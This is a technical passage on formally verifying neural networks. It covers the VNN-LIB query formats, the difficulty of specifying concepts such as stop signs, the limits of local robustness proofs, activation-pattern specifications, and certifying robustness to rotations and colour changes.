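To require that a₀ is positive, the writer has to solve these equations for a₀ and put 0.5(x₀ + x₁) > 0 in the file. With n inputs, the textbook method for solving such equations can take on the order of n³ steps. For a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, that is about 480 million steps.

Each input also needs a line to declare it and two more for its range, so a query about even a small image runs to thousands of lines, too many for anyone to check by reading.

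Some properties can't be expressed in VNN-LIB 1, however long the query. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that each query concerns a single run of one network. A query therefore can't compare a network with its compressed copy, or compare the network's outputs for two different inputs. The format also can't refer to hidden neurons, the units between the input and the output.

Finally, version 1 had no formal grammar and no formal semantics (a rule for deriving the exact mathematical problem from the text of a query). Each team wrote its own program to read the files, and Roy and colleagues report that tools came to accept mutually incompatible variants. ONNX, the standard format for trained networks, has no formal semantics either. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of convolution, the basic operation of most image networks, which the ONNX documentation describes in one sentence without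 a formula.

### Changing the network to fit the format

A query can only constrain the network's outputs, but the person writing it can change the network. Several competition benchmarks get around the limits of the query format this way, and Ladner and colleagues reproduce the benchmark proposers' explanations.

The LinearizeNN benchmark concerns a network f that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Its proposers had approximated f with linear formulas, each valid in one region, and wanted to prove that f stays close to them:

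Ax + b + L ≤ f(x) ≤ Ax + b + U

Here A and b define the linear formula, and L and U are fixed margins. The limits on the output change with the input x, and the proposers saw no way to write this in VNN-LIB. So they added a skip connection, which carries the inputs past all the other layers to the end of the network, and a linear layer after it. The enlarged network can compute f(x) − (Ax + b), and the query only needs to require the result to lie between L and U.

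In the power-flow benchmark, ml4acopf, a network predicts settings for an electricity grid from the load at each point. The settings must balance power flows at every node and keep transmission lines, generators and voltages within their limits. Checking these constraints takes squares, sines and cosines. Since the query format has no trigonometric functions, the benchmark computes the formulas in a second part of the network, which outputs how badly the predicted settings violate each constraint. The query then needs only simple inequalities that require the violations to stay below a tolerance, although a verifier still needs bounds for sines and cosines to handle the network.

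Neither change affects what the original network computes, but part of the specification is now in the network file, where mistakes are harder to notice. If the power balance formula had a sign error, the query would look the same, and a verifier could return a valid proof about the wrong formula.

In other benchmarks, the proposers replaced the system they wanted to verify. NN4Sys includes a learned index, which predicts where a database stores a record. The original index is a tree of networks, in which the first network's prediction determines which network runs next. Verifiers handle this switch badly or not at all, so the proposers trained one larger network to do the whole job. A proof about the larger network doesn't carry over to the tree, because the two are different functions. LSNC-ReLU, a benchmark on the stability of a small drone, similarly replaces the equations of the drone's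 motion with a ReLU network trained to approximate them, which avoids trigonometric functions. A verifier proves that the approximate drone is stable, but someone still has to show that the approximation error doesn't matter.

### Monotonicity and other properties of several runs

A network is monotone in one of its inputs if raising that input, while all the others stay the same, never lowers the output:

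for all x and x′, if xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ and xₖ = x′ₖ for every other input k, then f(x) ≤ f(x′)

People often want networks that work with measured quantities to be monotonic. For example, an estimate of how many database records match a search shouldn't fall when the search becomes broader. NN4Sys includes monotonicity properties for such estimates.

The maximum of two numbers is monotone in both of them, but Bollig's approximation of it is not. Its output falls from 10.853 to 9.994 when the inputs change from (10, 0) to (10, 10). Monotonicity allows either output by itself, so one has to compare the two runs to see the violation. Computer scientists call a condition on several runs, such as monotonicity, a hyperproperty.

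Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, describe a general way to turn such conditions into ordinary queries. They join copies of the network into one larger network. For Bollig's network and its second input, the larger network can take three numbers a, b and c, each between 0 and 10, and work as follows:

1. A first part forms the two input pairs (a, min(b, c)) and (a, max(b, c)).
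2. Two copies of f process one pair each.
3. A last part subtracts the first copy's output from the second's.

The network f is monotone in its second input exactly when the final result is never negative. This is a standard query, with a box of inputs and one linear inequality on the output. For a = 10, b = 0 and c = 10, the result is 9.994 − 10.853 = −0.859, which refutes the property. The first part needs no training because ReLU units can compute a minimum exactly, as they can a maximum:

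min(b, c) = b − ReLU(b − c)

The monotonicity example that Boetius and Leue print is slightly different. It orders the two values of the chosen input but lets all the other inputs differ between the runs. For the true maximum, this version would compare (10, 0) with (0, 5). The second input rises from 0 to 5 while the output falls from 10 to 5, so the maximum fails the test even though it is monotone. Using the same number a in both pairs fixes this. The printed formula is precise, and a verifier could check it, but it doesn't express the sentence that introduces it.

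The same construction works for global robustness and for limits on how fast the output can change. It also covers dependency fairness, which requires that people who differ only in a sensitive attribute get the same classification. If the attribute has five values, the larger network contains five copies. Boetius and Leue consider this definition of fairness too simple. A network that never receives the attribute satisfies it automatically, but hiding the attribute is known not to ensure fairness in practice.

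Joining copies of a network makes verification harder. Two copies have twice as many ReLUs, which squares the number of on-off combinations. The bounds also get looser. If a verifier has only the bounds 0 and 11 for f, it can only bound the difference between the copies between −11 and 11, even when both receive the same input. Boetius and Leue report no experiments, so their paper doesn't show how large a network the method can handle. Roy and colleagues add two practical objections to merging networks in one file. The verifier doesn't detect that the two halves are the same network, so it can't reuse the bounds from one half in the other. The verified file is also no longer the one that runs in the product.

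### VNN-LIB 2.0

The second version of the format removes the need for many of these workarounds. Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced it that December, and Roy and colleagues published its theoretical foundations in May 2026. A query can now declare several networks and state that two of them are the same. Apart from the line that gives the version, the search for a violation of monotonicity in Bollig's network takes this form:

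```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [2])
  (declare-output V real [1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= X[0] 10.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.0) (<= X[1] 10.0)))
(assert (and (>= U[1] 0.0) (<= U[1] 10.0)))
(assert (== X[0] U[0]))
(assert (<= X[1] U[1]))
(assert (> Y[0] V[0]))
```

The last three lines require that the first input is the same in both runs, the second doesn't fall, and the output falls. The term "equal-to" declares that f and g are the same network, so the verifier can use the bounds for one run in the other. The weaker term "isomorphic-to" is for two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining.

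Version 2.0 also lets a query refer to hidden neurons and to networks with several inputs or outputs, such as one that takes an image and data about it. Each variable has a declared number type. With an ordinary computer type such as float32, the query is about the rounded numbers the computer uses. The type "real", as in the example, lets the verifier treat values as exact real numbers. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that a proof about exact real numbers may not hold for the running program, but readers can now tell from the query which kind of proof it is.

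Giving the format an exact meaning was difficult because every query depends on a network in another file, and ONNX has no formal semantics and keeps changing. Roy and colleagues deal with this by introducing a "network theory", a list of everything a network format has to define before a query about it has a meaning. The list includes the number types, a way to refer to the output of any step in the network, the mathematical function that produces that output, and the meaning of basic arithmetic and comparisons. They define VNN-LIB 2.0 in terms of this list rather than any version of ONNX, so its definition stays the same when ONNX changes and only the ONNX entries need updating. They also wrote the whole definition in Agda, a programming language with computer-checked proofs, to rule out internal contradictions.

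A query therefore has an exact meaning once someone has filled in the list for ONNX, which no one has done officially. A working group formed in 2024 to write a formal semantics for part of ONNX but had not announced a release date by 2026.

Several limits of the first version remain. The arithmetic is limited to addition, subtraction and multiplication, so a query can't express the exact condition for an approaching intruder. The writer also has to describe counterexamples instead of the desired behaviour, and work with rescaled inputs.

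Tools adopted the new format quickly, at least for queries that the old one could express. Daggitt's announcement came with free software for reading the files, which in tests ran between 2 and 1,000 times as fast as the code in some existing verifiers. In the 2026 competition, as Ladner and colleagues report, all 24 benchmarks in the regular track came in both versions. Tools could read most of the new files and used the old ones when a new file contained something they didn't support. Only four benchmarks, with 200 of the competition's 3,618 queries, came in version 2.0 alone. They include one on the monotonicity of ACAS Xu networks and one on pairs of ACAS Xu networks with the same structure. All four were in the smaller extended track, where six tools scored points, compared with twelve in the regular track. α,β-CROWN had or shared the best score on every benchmark in the extended track.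 The developers of PyRAT, which came third, had extended it to handle relations between several inputs and networks.

### Writing specifications in a higher-level language

VNN-LIB is a format for exchange between programs, and even version 2.0 is tedious to write by hand. CAISAR, a platform from the French research institute CEA List and its partners, lets people write specifications in a language closer to ordinary mathematics and generates the queries from them. Cordeiro and colleagues give an example for images of handwritten digits. The user defines robustness once, as a condition on any network, any image and any distance ε. A few more lines specify the network file, the image file and the value of ε (0.01). CAISAR then generates the queries for all the images and can send them to many verifiers. The definition is short enough to read and check, and it can be reused for other networks.

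Researchers disagree about how much of the new expressiveness CAISAR offers. Cordeiro and colleagues, some of whom develop CAISAR, write that it can handle specifications about several networks. Daggitt and colleagues, who work on a competing language called Vehicle, write that existing languages, including CAISAR, let a specification use only one network, only once, and allow only a restricted set of transformations between the writer's quantities and the network's inputs. The restriction on transformations would often prevent an engineer from writing Property 3 in feet and radians. Daggitt and colleagues have a method that automatically rewrites the writer's quantities in terms of the network's inputs, and in their tests its running time grew linearly with the number of inputs.

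A better translator can't remove every restriction, because verifiers only check whether some input satisfies a list of conditions. For example, a requirement might be that for every position of the intruder, there is some speed of the own aircraft at which the network advises a turn. Daggitt and colleagues exclude requirements that combine "for every" with "there is" in this way, because neither the verifiers nor the format supports them.

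### Concepts that have no input variable

People use all the languages and formats in this section to state relations between numbers that the network receives or computes. Property 3 is easy to state because "directly ahead" refers to the angle θ, which is one of the inputs. Sensors and tracking software detect the other aircraft and calculate its position before an ACAS Xu network runs, so the query never has to define what an aircraft is.

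A network that receives camera images often has to detect the object itself, and it has no input for whether a stop sign is present. A writer can declare an input called "image" in VNN-LIB 2.0 or define a condition called "contains_stop_sign" in CAISAR, but the names don't affect the mathematics, and the condition must still be defined in terms of pixels. Access to hidden neurons doesn't provide that definition. A query could require the car to brake whenever a certain neuron is active, and that neuron might respond to most of the stop signs in a test set, but the proof wouldn't cover signs that fail to activate it.

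## Why image classifiers are checked for robustness instead

Nobody has written a condition on pixel values that holds for pictures of stop signs and for no others. Xie and colleagues argue that we should expect this, because people train networks for tasks they can't put into rules. Most proofs about image networks therefore concern local robustness, which needs only labelled photographs.

### The stop-sign argument

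The argument is about the requirement that a car decelerates as soon as a stop sign appears in front of it. It has four steps:

1. A query about this requirement needs an input condition P that holds for exactly those images that show a stop sign.
2. P can only refer to pixel values, so it has to capture every position, shape, colour and angle in which a stop sign can appear.
3. Anyone who had P could program a detector that checks P on each camera image, and wouldn't need to train a network.
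4. People train networks for this task because they don't know how to write such a program.

Xie and colleagues conclude that formalising the requirement is "extremely difficult, if not impossible". In *CAMUS*, Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) make the same argument about pedestrians and add weather and light to what P must cover. They point out that the output condition has the same problem, because stating that the car avoids all pedestrians in an image requires knowing where they are, and a method that found them without mistakes would already have solved the original task.

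Step 3 holds for the conditions that most verifiers accept. These conditions consist of arithmetic and comparisons, so a computer can evaluate them on any image. However, the resulting detector might be too slow for a car.

However, the argument doesn't prove that P can't exist. A digital camera can produce only finitely many different images, so a complete list of those that show a stop sign would be a valid P. A trained detector is also a formula in the pixel values, and if it were right about every image, it would also be a valid P. But nobody could confirm that either was right without looking at the images, and there are far too many of them. Nobody yet has a definition that people can check by reading it. The argument gives good reason to doubt that anyone will find one soon, since that would amount to solving object recognition by hand.

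Xie and colleagues cite *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016), which makes a more limited claim. It describes writing such specifications as "hard, perhaps even impossible" if the task involves a version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human. In such tasks, human judgement is the only standard for the right answer. Stop signs are an easier case because regulations fix the shape, colour and lettering of the metal plate, but P has to describe pictures of the plate, which the regulations don't cover.

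A partial definition can also be enough. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, a 2018 assessment of the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262, gives the example of a rule that a pedestrian must be less than 8 feet tall. It suggests that when the trained detector is unsure, a simple program can treat every object below that height as a pedestrian. This rule is precise and easy to check, but it only covers height, so another component still has to find the object and measure it.

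Girard-Satabin and colleagues instead use a simulator g, which draws an image from a description s of a scene. The description includes the number and positions of the pedestrians, so the property can refer to them directly:

for all s, Φ(s, f(g(s)))

Here Φ might state that the command f(g(s)) avoids every pedestrian listed in s. The set of pedestrian images is then every image the simulator can draw with a pedestrian in it. This defines the set but gives no easy way to recognise a pedestrian in a given photograph, because one would have to search for a scene that produces the photograph. Step 3 therefore doesn't apply to this definition. However, the proof covers only the simulator's pedestrians, and Girard-Satabin and colleagues tried the method only on a toy driving problem. Xie and colleagues instead put a second network, trained to detect stop signs, into the specification.

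### Examples in place of a definition

The usual specification consists of small regions around training examples. These regions are meant to approximate the inputs that a network will receive in operation, which Cordeiro and colleagues call the data manifold. The manifold is usually a small part of all possible inputs, and there is no reason to require any particular behaviour outside it.

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) call this approach "data as specification". It assumes that every image in a region deserves the same label as the example at its centre, and that the regions together contain most of the images the network will be given. The labels also have to be right. Geng and colleagues show a handwritten digit that is labelled as a 7 in its dataset but could be read as a 1. A robustness check around such an example would require the network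 to give a doubtful answer.

To see what a region contains, take a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the size of the pictures in CIFAR-10. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the image consists of 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255. Let ε be one step, so that each number can go down by one, stay the same or go up by one. The number of images in the box is then about

3³⁰⁷² ≈ 5 × 10¹⁴⁶⁵

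(or somewhat less, if some values are already at 0 or 255).

Shifting the picture by one pixel gives each number the value of its neighbour, so the shifted picture stays in the box only if no two neighbouring values differ by more than one step. At the edge of a stop sign, where white meets red, neighbouring green values might differ by 200. The shifted picture is then far outside the box, although a person would see the same sign. The box also contains only about one in 10⁵⁹³² of all images of this size.

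Making the box larger doesn't solve the problem. The box would have to allow changes of 200 steps to include the shifted picture. But at 128 steps, the box around any image already contains the plain grey picture in which every value is 128. The boxes around a stop sign and a speed-limit sign would both contain this grey picture, and no network could give it both labels. Shifts, rotations and changes of lighting need input sets of a different shape.

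### What a proof of robustness establishes

A proof of local robustness shows that the network's output label is constant throughout one box. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) defines the property, as many other papers do, by comparing the network's labels with the one it gives at the centre. By this definition, a network that classifies a stop sign as a speed-limit sign throughout the box is robust, and so is one that labels every image "stop sign". A query that uses the true label also checks that the network is right at the centre. Correctness in the rest of the box still depends on the assumption that the true label is the same for every image in it.

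Trained networks can also have similar accuracy but different robustness. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 handwritten digits. The networks differed only in the random numbers used in training, and all classified about 99.5% of the test images correctly. Le and Cao then gave α,β-CROWN five minutes per image to prove robustness for 100 test images. At a radius of 0.007, it succeeded for 54.3% of them on average, but the standard deviation between networks was 28.9 percentage points, compared with 0.057 for accuracy. Some of the failures may be robust cases that the verifier couldn't prove in time, and ten networks are a small sample. Even so, the number of proofs varied widely among networks with nearly identical accuracy.

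Le and Cao also tested whether a network with many proofs on one set of images has many on another. They split the 100 images into halves and counted the proofs in each. For MNIST, the correlation between the two counts was at least 0.966. For networks that detect frost in photographs of the surface of Mars, it fell as low as 0.311, so the number of proofs for one batch of photographs was a poor guide even to the number for another batch from the same source.

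Failure to be robust isn't always a mistake either. Izza and Marques-Silva give the example of a classifier with one input, trained on 0, 0.3 and 0.4 with label 0 and on 0.7 and 1 with label 1. It switches labels at about 0.695 and classifies all five points correctly. It isn't robust at 0.7, because 0.69 gets the other label, but the training data don't determine which label 0.69 should have.

Izza and Marques-Silva go further and call efforts to certify robustness futile. They criticise a definition of certified robustness that promises a guarantee around any input, which is impossible for the same reason as strict global robustness. This is a good objection to that promise, but it doesn't affect proofs for particular photographs, provided that nobody treats them as a guarantee about all inputs.

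### Whether the boxes contain new images

A proof about training images would be much more useful if new images fell inside the proven boxes. Geng and colleagues tested this on MNIST by measuring the distance between every pair of images of the same digit. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the distance is the largest difference in any single pixel. For every digit, even the two closest images were clearly more than 0.05 apart, the largest radius used in the 2021 verification competition.

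The reason is partly how distance is measured. Ink and background have nearly opposite values, so if a pen stroke is one pixel further left in one image than in another, the distance between the images is already close to 1. Two people's handwriting will almost always differ by at least a pixel somewhere.

Robustness can't be proved for larger boxes, because the network makes mistakes too close to the examples. Geng and colleagues show a training image of a 1 and an altered copy, at a distance of 0.2, that the network classifies as an 8. A box around the training image in which the network is robust must therefore reach less than 0.2 from it. This is the closest training image to one of the test images of a 1, but that test image is more than 0.2 away and so lies outside the box. They report that neighbourhoods of the training images can cover 0% of the test images. This result is for one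 simple dataset and one measure of distance, but the calculation with the shifted picture suggests that colour photographs have the same problem.

### Changes that alter the true label

If a network were trained well enough to be robust over much larger boxes, those boxes might contain images that deserve a different label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for such images in MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Given an image of a digit, their program finds the closest training image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and changes the original towards it as far as ε permits. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the same limit.

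Forty people viewed the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% agreed on a new label. At ε = 0.4, 37% of the automatic changes and 88% of those made by hand succeeded. At ε = 0.3, the figures were 21% and 26%.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested the images on a network from earlier work, which came with a proof that its accuracy on the test set stays at 87% or more under any change of up to 0.4. The network gave the original label to 96% of the 100 automatically altered images, but matched the people's labels on only 63%. On the 50 images made by hand, it matched their labels on 12%. The proof is mathematically correct, but its specification is wrong. Wherever the proof applies and people see a new digit, it guarantees that the network keeps the old label and so makes a mistake.

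No choice of radius avoids this in general. Tramèr and colleagues show two altered versions of a photograph of a goldfinch. One replaces the bird with a pineapple, and the other adds random noise too faint for people to notice. Both are equally far from the original by the usual straight-line measure, so a specification that covers all images within a given straight-line distance includes both or neither. Boxes, which limit how much any single value can change, have the same problem with other alterations. Tramèr and colleagues cite a case in which changes of up to 16/255 made a picture of a cat look like a shower curtain, while random changes of the same size had no meaning.

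A better measure of distance would help, but they prove that a perfect one would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. A perfect measure here is one aligned with human judgement, meaning that every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Anyone with such a measure could classify every image correctly by storing one labelled example of each class and giving each new image the label of the closest example. This is a provable version of the stop-sign argument, in which the distance measure would contain a complete solution to the recognition task.

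How much this matters for current proofs depends on the radius. A radius of 0.4 is eight times the largest in the 2021 competition. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 pictures, while Qin and colleagues' proofs for that dataset went up to 6/255. At such small radii, the assumption that the label stays the same is usually safe. But Tramèr and colleagues found that even training for robustness to changes below 0.1 made networks more likely than ordinary ones to miss a real change of digit. Training for robustness inside the proven boxes can therefore cause errors on images well outside them.

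### Activation patterns as specifications

The boxes are too small to contain new images and too large to preserve the label, which suggests that a box is the wrong shape. Geng and colleagues propose describing a class by how the network reacts to it. For any input, each ReLU is either on or off. A neural activation pattern assigns a required state to some of the ReLUs, and its input set contains every input that produces those states.

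The three-unit network from the explanation of branch and bound shows how this works. Its units compute ReLU(x + 1), ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 1). At x = 0.5, and at every other x between 0 and 1, the first two are on and the third is off. A pattern that lists only the middle unit as on covers every positive x, so listing fewer units covers more inputs. In a network with many inputs, these regions can have irregular shapes that no box would fit. The verifier also has less work to do, because it doesn't have to split on a ReLU whose state the pattern already fixes.

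To find a pattern for a digit, Geng and colleagues run all its training images through the network. A unit enters the pattern as on if it is on for at least a share δ of them, and as off if it is off for at least that share. Lowering δ adds units, which makes the pattern stricter. They then count the test images that match. For the digit 1, the test set has 1,135 images:

| δ | Test images of 1 that match the pattern | Images of other digits that match it |
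|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

With δ = 0.99, the verifier Marabou proved that the network assigns the label 1 to every input that matches the pattern, anywhere in the input space. The pattern covers 84% of the test images of the digit, while the boxes cover 0%. The digit 1 is the most favourable case. At the same δ, the patterns for the other digits cover 71% to 82% of their test images, and a few images of the wrong digit match them.

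Geng and colleagues also combined patterns with boxes. They took seven CIFAR-10 cases in which the box alone contains a counterexample, and added the condition that an input must match the pattern for the correct class. With the strictest patterns, they obtained proofs for six of the seven at a radius of 0.012 and for three at 0.12. Each proof rules out only one of the nine wrong labels.

The follow-up, *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), removes units from a pattern as long as the proof still succeeds. For one ACAS Xu network, boxes around three reference points covered 4.23% of the inputs that belong to "weak left". A pattern learned from the whole region covered 26.36%, and removing unnecessary units raised this to 32.43%. More boxes would have covered more inputs, so the comparison partly depends on using only three points. The method can estimate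 patterns for VGG-19, a large network for photographs, but verifying them remains impractical.

The main objection is that the patterns come from the network under test. If a network has learned to treat every red disc as a stop sign, red discs will tend to produce the same pattern as stop signs, and a verifier may prove that everything with this pattern gets the label "stop sign". That proof shows that the network's middle layers match its output. In the extreme case, the pattern could consist of the output "stop sign" itself, and the property would be true of any network. Only a comparison with labelled images can show whether a pattern corresponds to real stop signs, and this is a test on examples, which can't cover all inputs.

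Combining the pattern with a box has a related weakness. The network still mislabels the counterexamples in the box, and they still look like the original photograph, but they no longer count because they don't match the pattern.

Geng and colleagues intend to base specifications on the trained network, because they consider writing a specification for the input space no easier than programming the task directly. They suggest using a verified pattern as a certificate for individual predictions. A system could check each new image against the pattern and send those that don't match to a person or a safer fallback. This would filter out the known counterexamples that don't match, but it would still accept any red disc that does.

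### Robustness as a necessary condition

A correct network must be robust to changes too small to see, and this is the best argument for checking robustness. If two images look identical to people but the network finds a stop sign in only one, one of its answers must be wrong, and we can know this without defining a stop sign. A counterexample within a small enough box around a clear photograph is therefore a real error. Such errors can matter even without an attacker because, as Le and Cao note, sensor noise can also change an image slightly.

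This justifies robustness as one check among several. A counterexample is strong evidence against a network, but a proof only rules out one kind of failure near one photograph. Developers can prove robustness for more photographs by using a verifier's bounds during training, but according to *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024), the best accuracy this achieves on CIFAR-10 is typically half that of standard training. An engineer who chose a network only by its number of robustness proofs could therefore pick one that misses more stop signs.

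## Input sets that follow real changes in a scene or sentence

A box of pixel ranges around a photograph of a stop sign leaves out the same photograph tilted by a few degrees. An engineer can include the tilted copies by describing the change instead of the pixels. A rotation needs only one number, the angle θ, and a function g computes the altered image from it. The query then becomes

for all θ from −10° to 10°, Q(f(g(θ)))

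where f is the network and Q is the output condition, for example that "stop sign" gets the highest score. This range is easier to choose sensibly than a radius in pixel values. Anyone can look at a sign tilted by 10 degrees and decide that it is still a stop sign, or see that an arrow turned by 90 degrees has a new meaning.

Tests can't cover every angle by which an image might be rotated. In *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) point out that a complete test is possible only for changes with finitely many settings. For shifts by whole pixels, and for square patches that hide part of the image, they ran the network on every altered image, which took less than 1.4 seconds on average.

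### From an angle to pixel ranges

To rotate an image, a program goes through the positions in the new image, works out where each one was in the old image, and reads off the value there. Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, follow one pixel of a handwritten digit through this calculation. Their coordinates are odd numbers, so neighbouring pixels are 2 apart. After a turn of 45 degrees, the position (5, 1) gets its value from the point (2.83, 4.24) in the old image. No pixel has exactly these coordinates, so the program mixes the four surrounding pixels and gives the closest ones the most weight:

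new value = 0.03 p(1, 3) + 0.35 p(3, 3) + 0.05 p(1, 5) + 0.57 p(3, 5)

For this digit, the result is about 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights change with the angle, and after a large enough turn the result depends on four other pixels. The new pixel's value is therefore a curved function of the angle.

Balunović and colleagues then look at turns of up to 45 degrees in the opposite direction. At five sampled angles between 6 and 40 degrees, the pixel's value falls from 0.98 to 0.44, so a single range for this pixel must include at least 0.44 to 0.98. Calculating a range for every pixel in the same way gives a box, which a verifier can use like any other.

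The box contains every rotated image, so a proof for the box also holds for all the rotations. But it also contains many other images that no rotation produces, because each pixel can take any value in its range independently of the others. For example, one pixel can have its value from a 6-degree rotation while its neighbour has its value from a 40-degree rotation.

Suppose an image has two pixels, both 0.5, and a brightness change adds the same number b, between −0.1 and 0.1, to each. Both pixels then range from 0.4 to 0.6. If a network reports an edge when the second pixel exceeds the first by more than 0.1, no brightness change can cause a false report, because the two pixels always stay equal. But the box that lets each pixel vary separately over this range also contains the image (0.4, 0.6), where the difference is 0.2. A verifier given the box will correctly return this image as a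 counterexample, although no brightness change produces it. For a real photograph, the brightened copies form a line in a space with thousands of dimensions, while the box around that line extends in all of them.

### Keeping the angle in the calculation

Instead of a fixed range, we can give each pixel a lower and an upper limit that depend on the angle. Balunović and colleagues use straight lines as limits, in a system named DeepG. For the lower limit of the example pixel, with θ in radians, it works as follows:

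1. DeepG finds the line that fits most closely under the five sampled values. This is 1.07 − 0.9θ.
2. The true curve may dip below this line between the samples. DeepG computes a limit on how steeply the gap between them can change, and uses it to search the whole range of angles. It finds that the line is too high by at most 0.08, plus a tolerance of 0.02.
3. It lowers the line by 0.10, to 0.97 − 0.9θ. This limit holds at every angle in the range.

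All pixels share the same θ, so if one pixel has its value for 6 degrees, the limits for its neighbour are also those for 6 degrees. This excludes most of the mixed images. Some remain because each pixel can still take any value between its two lines.

Balunović and colleagues compared the two kinds of input set with the same verifier and similar computing time, counting only images that the network classified correctly. For MNIST digits rotated by up to 30 degrees either way, the verifier found proofs for 7.1% of the images using boxes and 87.8% using DeepG's lines. For shifts of up to two pixels in each direction, including fractions of a pixel, the figures were 0% and 77%. For CIFAR-10 photographs rotated by up to 10 degrees, they were 28.4% and 87.8%.

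These networks had special training. With ordinary training, random shifts of up to two pixels made the MNIST network misclassify 52% of the images, and DeepG could prove the property for only 12%. Balunović and colleagues had to train the network on shifted digits and adversarial pixel noise to raise that to 77%. This didn't reduce its accuracy on unaltered digits.

### The change as extra layers

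Mohapatra and colleagues write the change itself as a small neural network and put it in front of the classifier. For a pixel x, a contrast change c and a brightness change b, the new value is (1 + c)x + b, cut off at 0 and 1. Two ReLU units compute this exactly:

new value = ReLU((1 + c)x + b) − ReLU((1 + c)x + b − 1)

The photograph is fixed, so x is a constant and becomes one of the weights. The only inputs of the enlarged network are b and c. An ordinary verifier can handle the query without special support for photographs. In the two-pixel example, the extra layer outputs 0.5 + b twice. When a verifier that uses linear bounds subtracts one output from the other, b cancels and the difference is correctly 0. With interval bounds alone, the verifier would again treat the pixels as independent.

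Mohapatra and colleagues tested the method on networks including one for German road signs. The table gives the largest colour changes they could prove safe, averaged over test images. For each image, the proof had to rule out one randomly chosen wrong label. Hue is measured from 0 to 6, and the other two quantities from 0 to 1.

| Change | Box with its own range for each pixel | Extra layers | Extra layers, with the range split into parts | Change at which a grid search found an error |
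|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 0.091 | 0.771 | 2.310 | 2.388 |
| Saturation | 0.020 | 0.380 | 0.435 | 0.444 |
| Lightness | 0.005 | 0.134 | 0.332 | 0.365 |

The proven range for lightness grew by a factor of 66, from a change too small to notice to about a third of the scale. The values in the last two columns are close, so the method leaves few changes undecided.

Rotation is harder to handle this way because straight lines poorly fit how a pixel's contribution changes with the angle. A given original pixel contributes nothing to a given new pixel at most angles, but a lot over a narrow range. On the same road-sign network, the extra layers alone gave proofs for only 0.041 degrees of rotation.

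Large rotation ranges must be split into pieces, even for a perfect classifier. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that if a verifier based on linear bounds certifies two images in a single pass, it also certifies their average. They show two rotated copies of a handwritten 3 whose average looks like an 8. To certify both copies in one pass, the verifier would have to prove that the classifier labels this 8 as a 3. A good classifier doesn't, so the pass fails. Splitting the range into small pieces avoids this because the average of two nearby rotations still looks like a 3.

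Verifying rotation can require dividing the range of angles into about 40,000 pieces, too many to verify separately. Mohapatra and colleagues compute the ranges inside the network for many small pieces, merge them, and derive one set of linear bounds from the merged ranges. The average proven rotation for the road-sign network rose to 31.5 degrees when they used steps of half a degree, each divided into 100 pieces. A grid search found errors at 33.4 degrees.

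### Faster bounds and smaller pieces

Bounding a rotation one operation at a time loses accuracy at every step. DeepG avoids this by fitting its lines to the whole transformation, but it solves a separate optimisation problem for each pixel. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) replaces those problems with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels together. The paper's program, Super-DeepG, adds the resulting bounds to the network as a special first layer. For MNIST digits rotated by up to 30 degrees, Super-DeepG and DeepG each proved the property for 98 of 100 test images, but Super-DeepG took 0.40 seconds per image and DeepG took 211. Part of this gain comes from hardware, since DeepG can't use a graphics processor.

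Super-DeepG can use the time it saves to split the range of angles into smaller pieces. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) instead follows each pixel's curve more closely, with limits made of several straight segments. When both methods use pieces of 6 degrees, the closer fit gives more proofs, 91% compared with 86% for Super-DeepG. With pieces of 1 degree, Super-DeepG reaches 98% and is still much faster than the other method. Cohen and colleagues couldn't run the competing program, so this comparison relies on its published results.

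Splitting can't make up for bounds that are too crude. FGV, an earlier program, bounds each operation separately with intervals and is very fast. On a CIFAR-10 network not trained for FGV, the share of images it could verify levelled off at 23%, even when Cohen and colleagues split a range of 20 degrees into ten million pieces. Super-DeepG verified 65% with 20 pieces. On an MNIST network trained for FGV, however, both programs verified about 94%, and FGV was about 85 times as fast.

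Larger images remain difficult. For a network that sorts 64-by-64-pixel pictures into 200 categories and had no special training for rotations, Super-DeepG proved robustness to rotations of up to 5 degrees either way for 18% of the images. Each proof used 500 pieces.

### Moving the camera

All these proofs concern one photograph turned, stretched or recoloured as a flat picture. A driver who changes lanes sees a stop sign from another direction and against another background, and rotating the first photograph cannot produce this view. To cover this view, g has to model the scene in three dimensions.

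The MetaRoom benchmark in the annual verification competition uses input sets that follow camera movements, for indoor robots. It represents rooms as dense clouds of coloured points, from which a program can calculate what a camera would see from any position. The networks sort the objects in view into 20 classes. In each query, the camera can either move along one axis or turn about another. Ladner and colleagues give 0.00001 metres and 0.00025 degrees as examples of the ranges.

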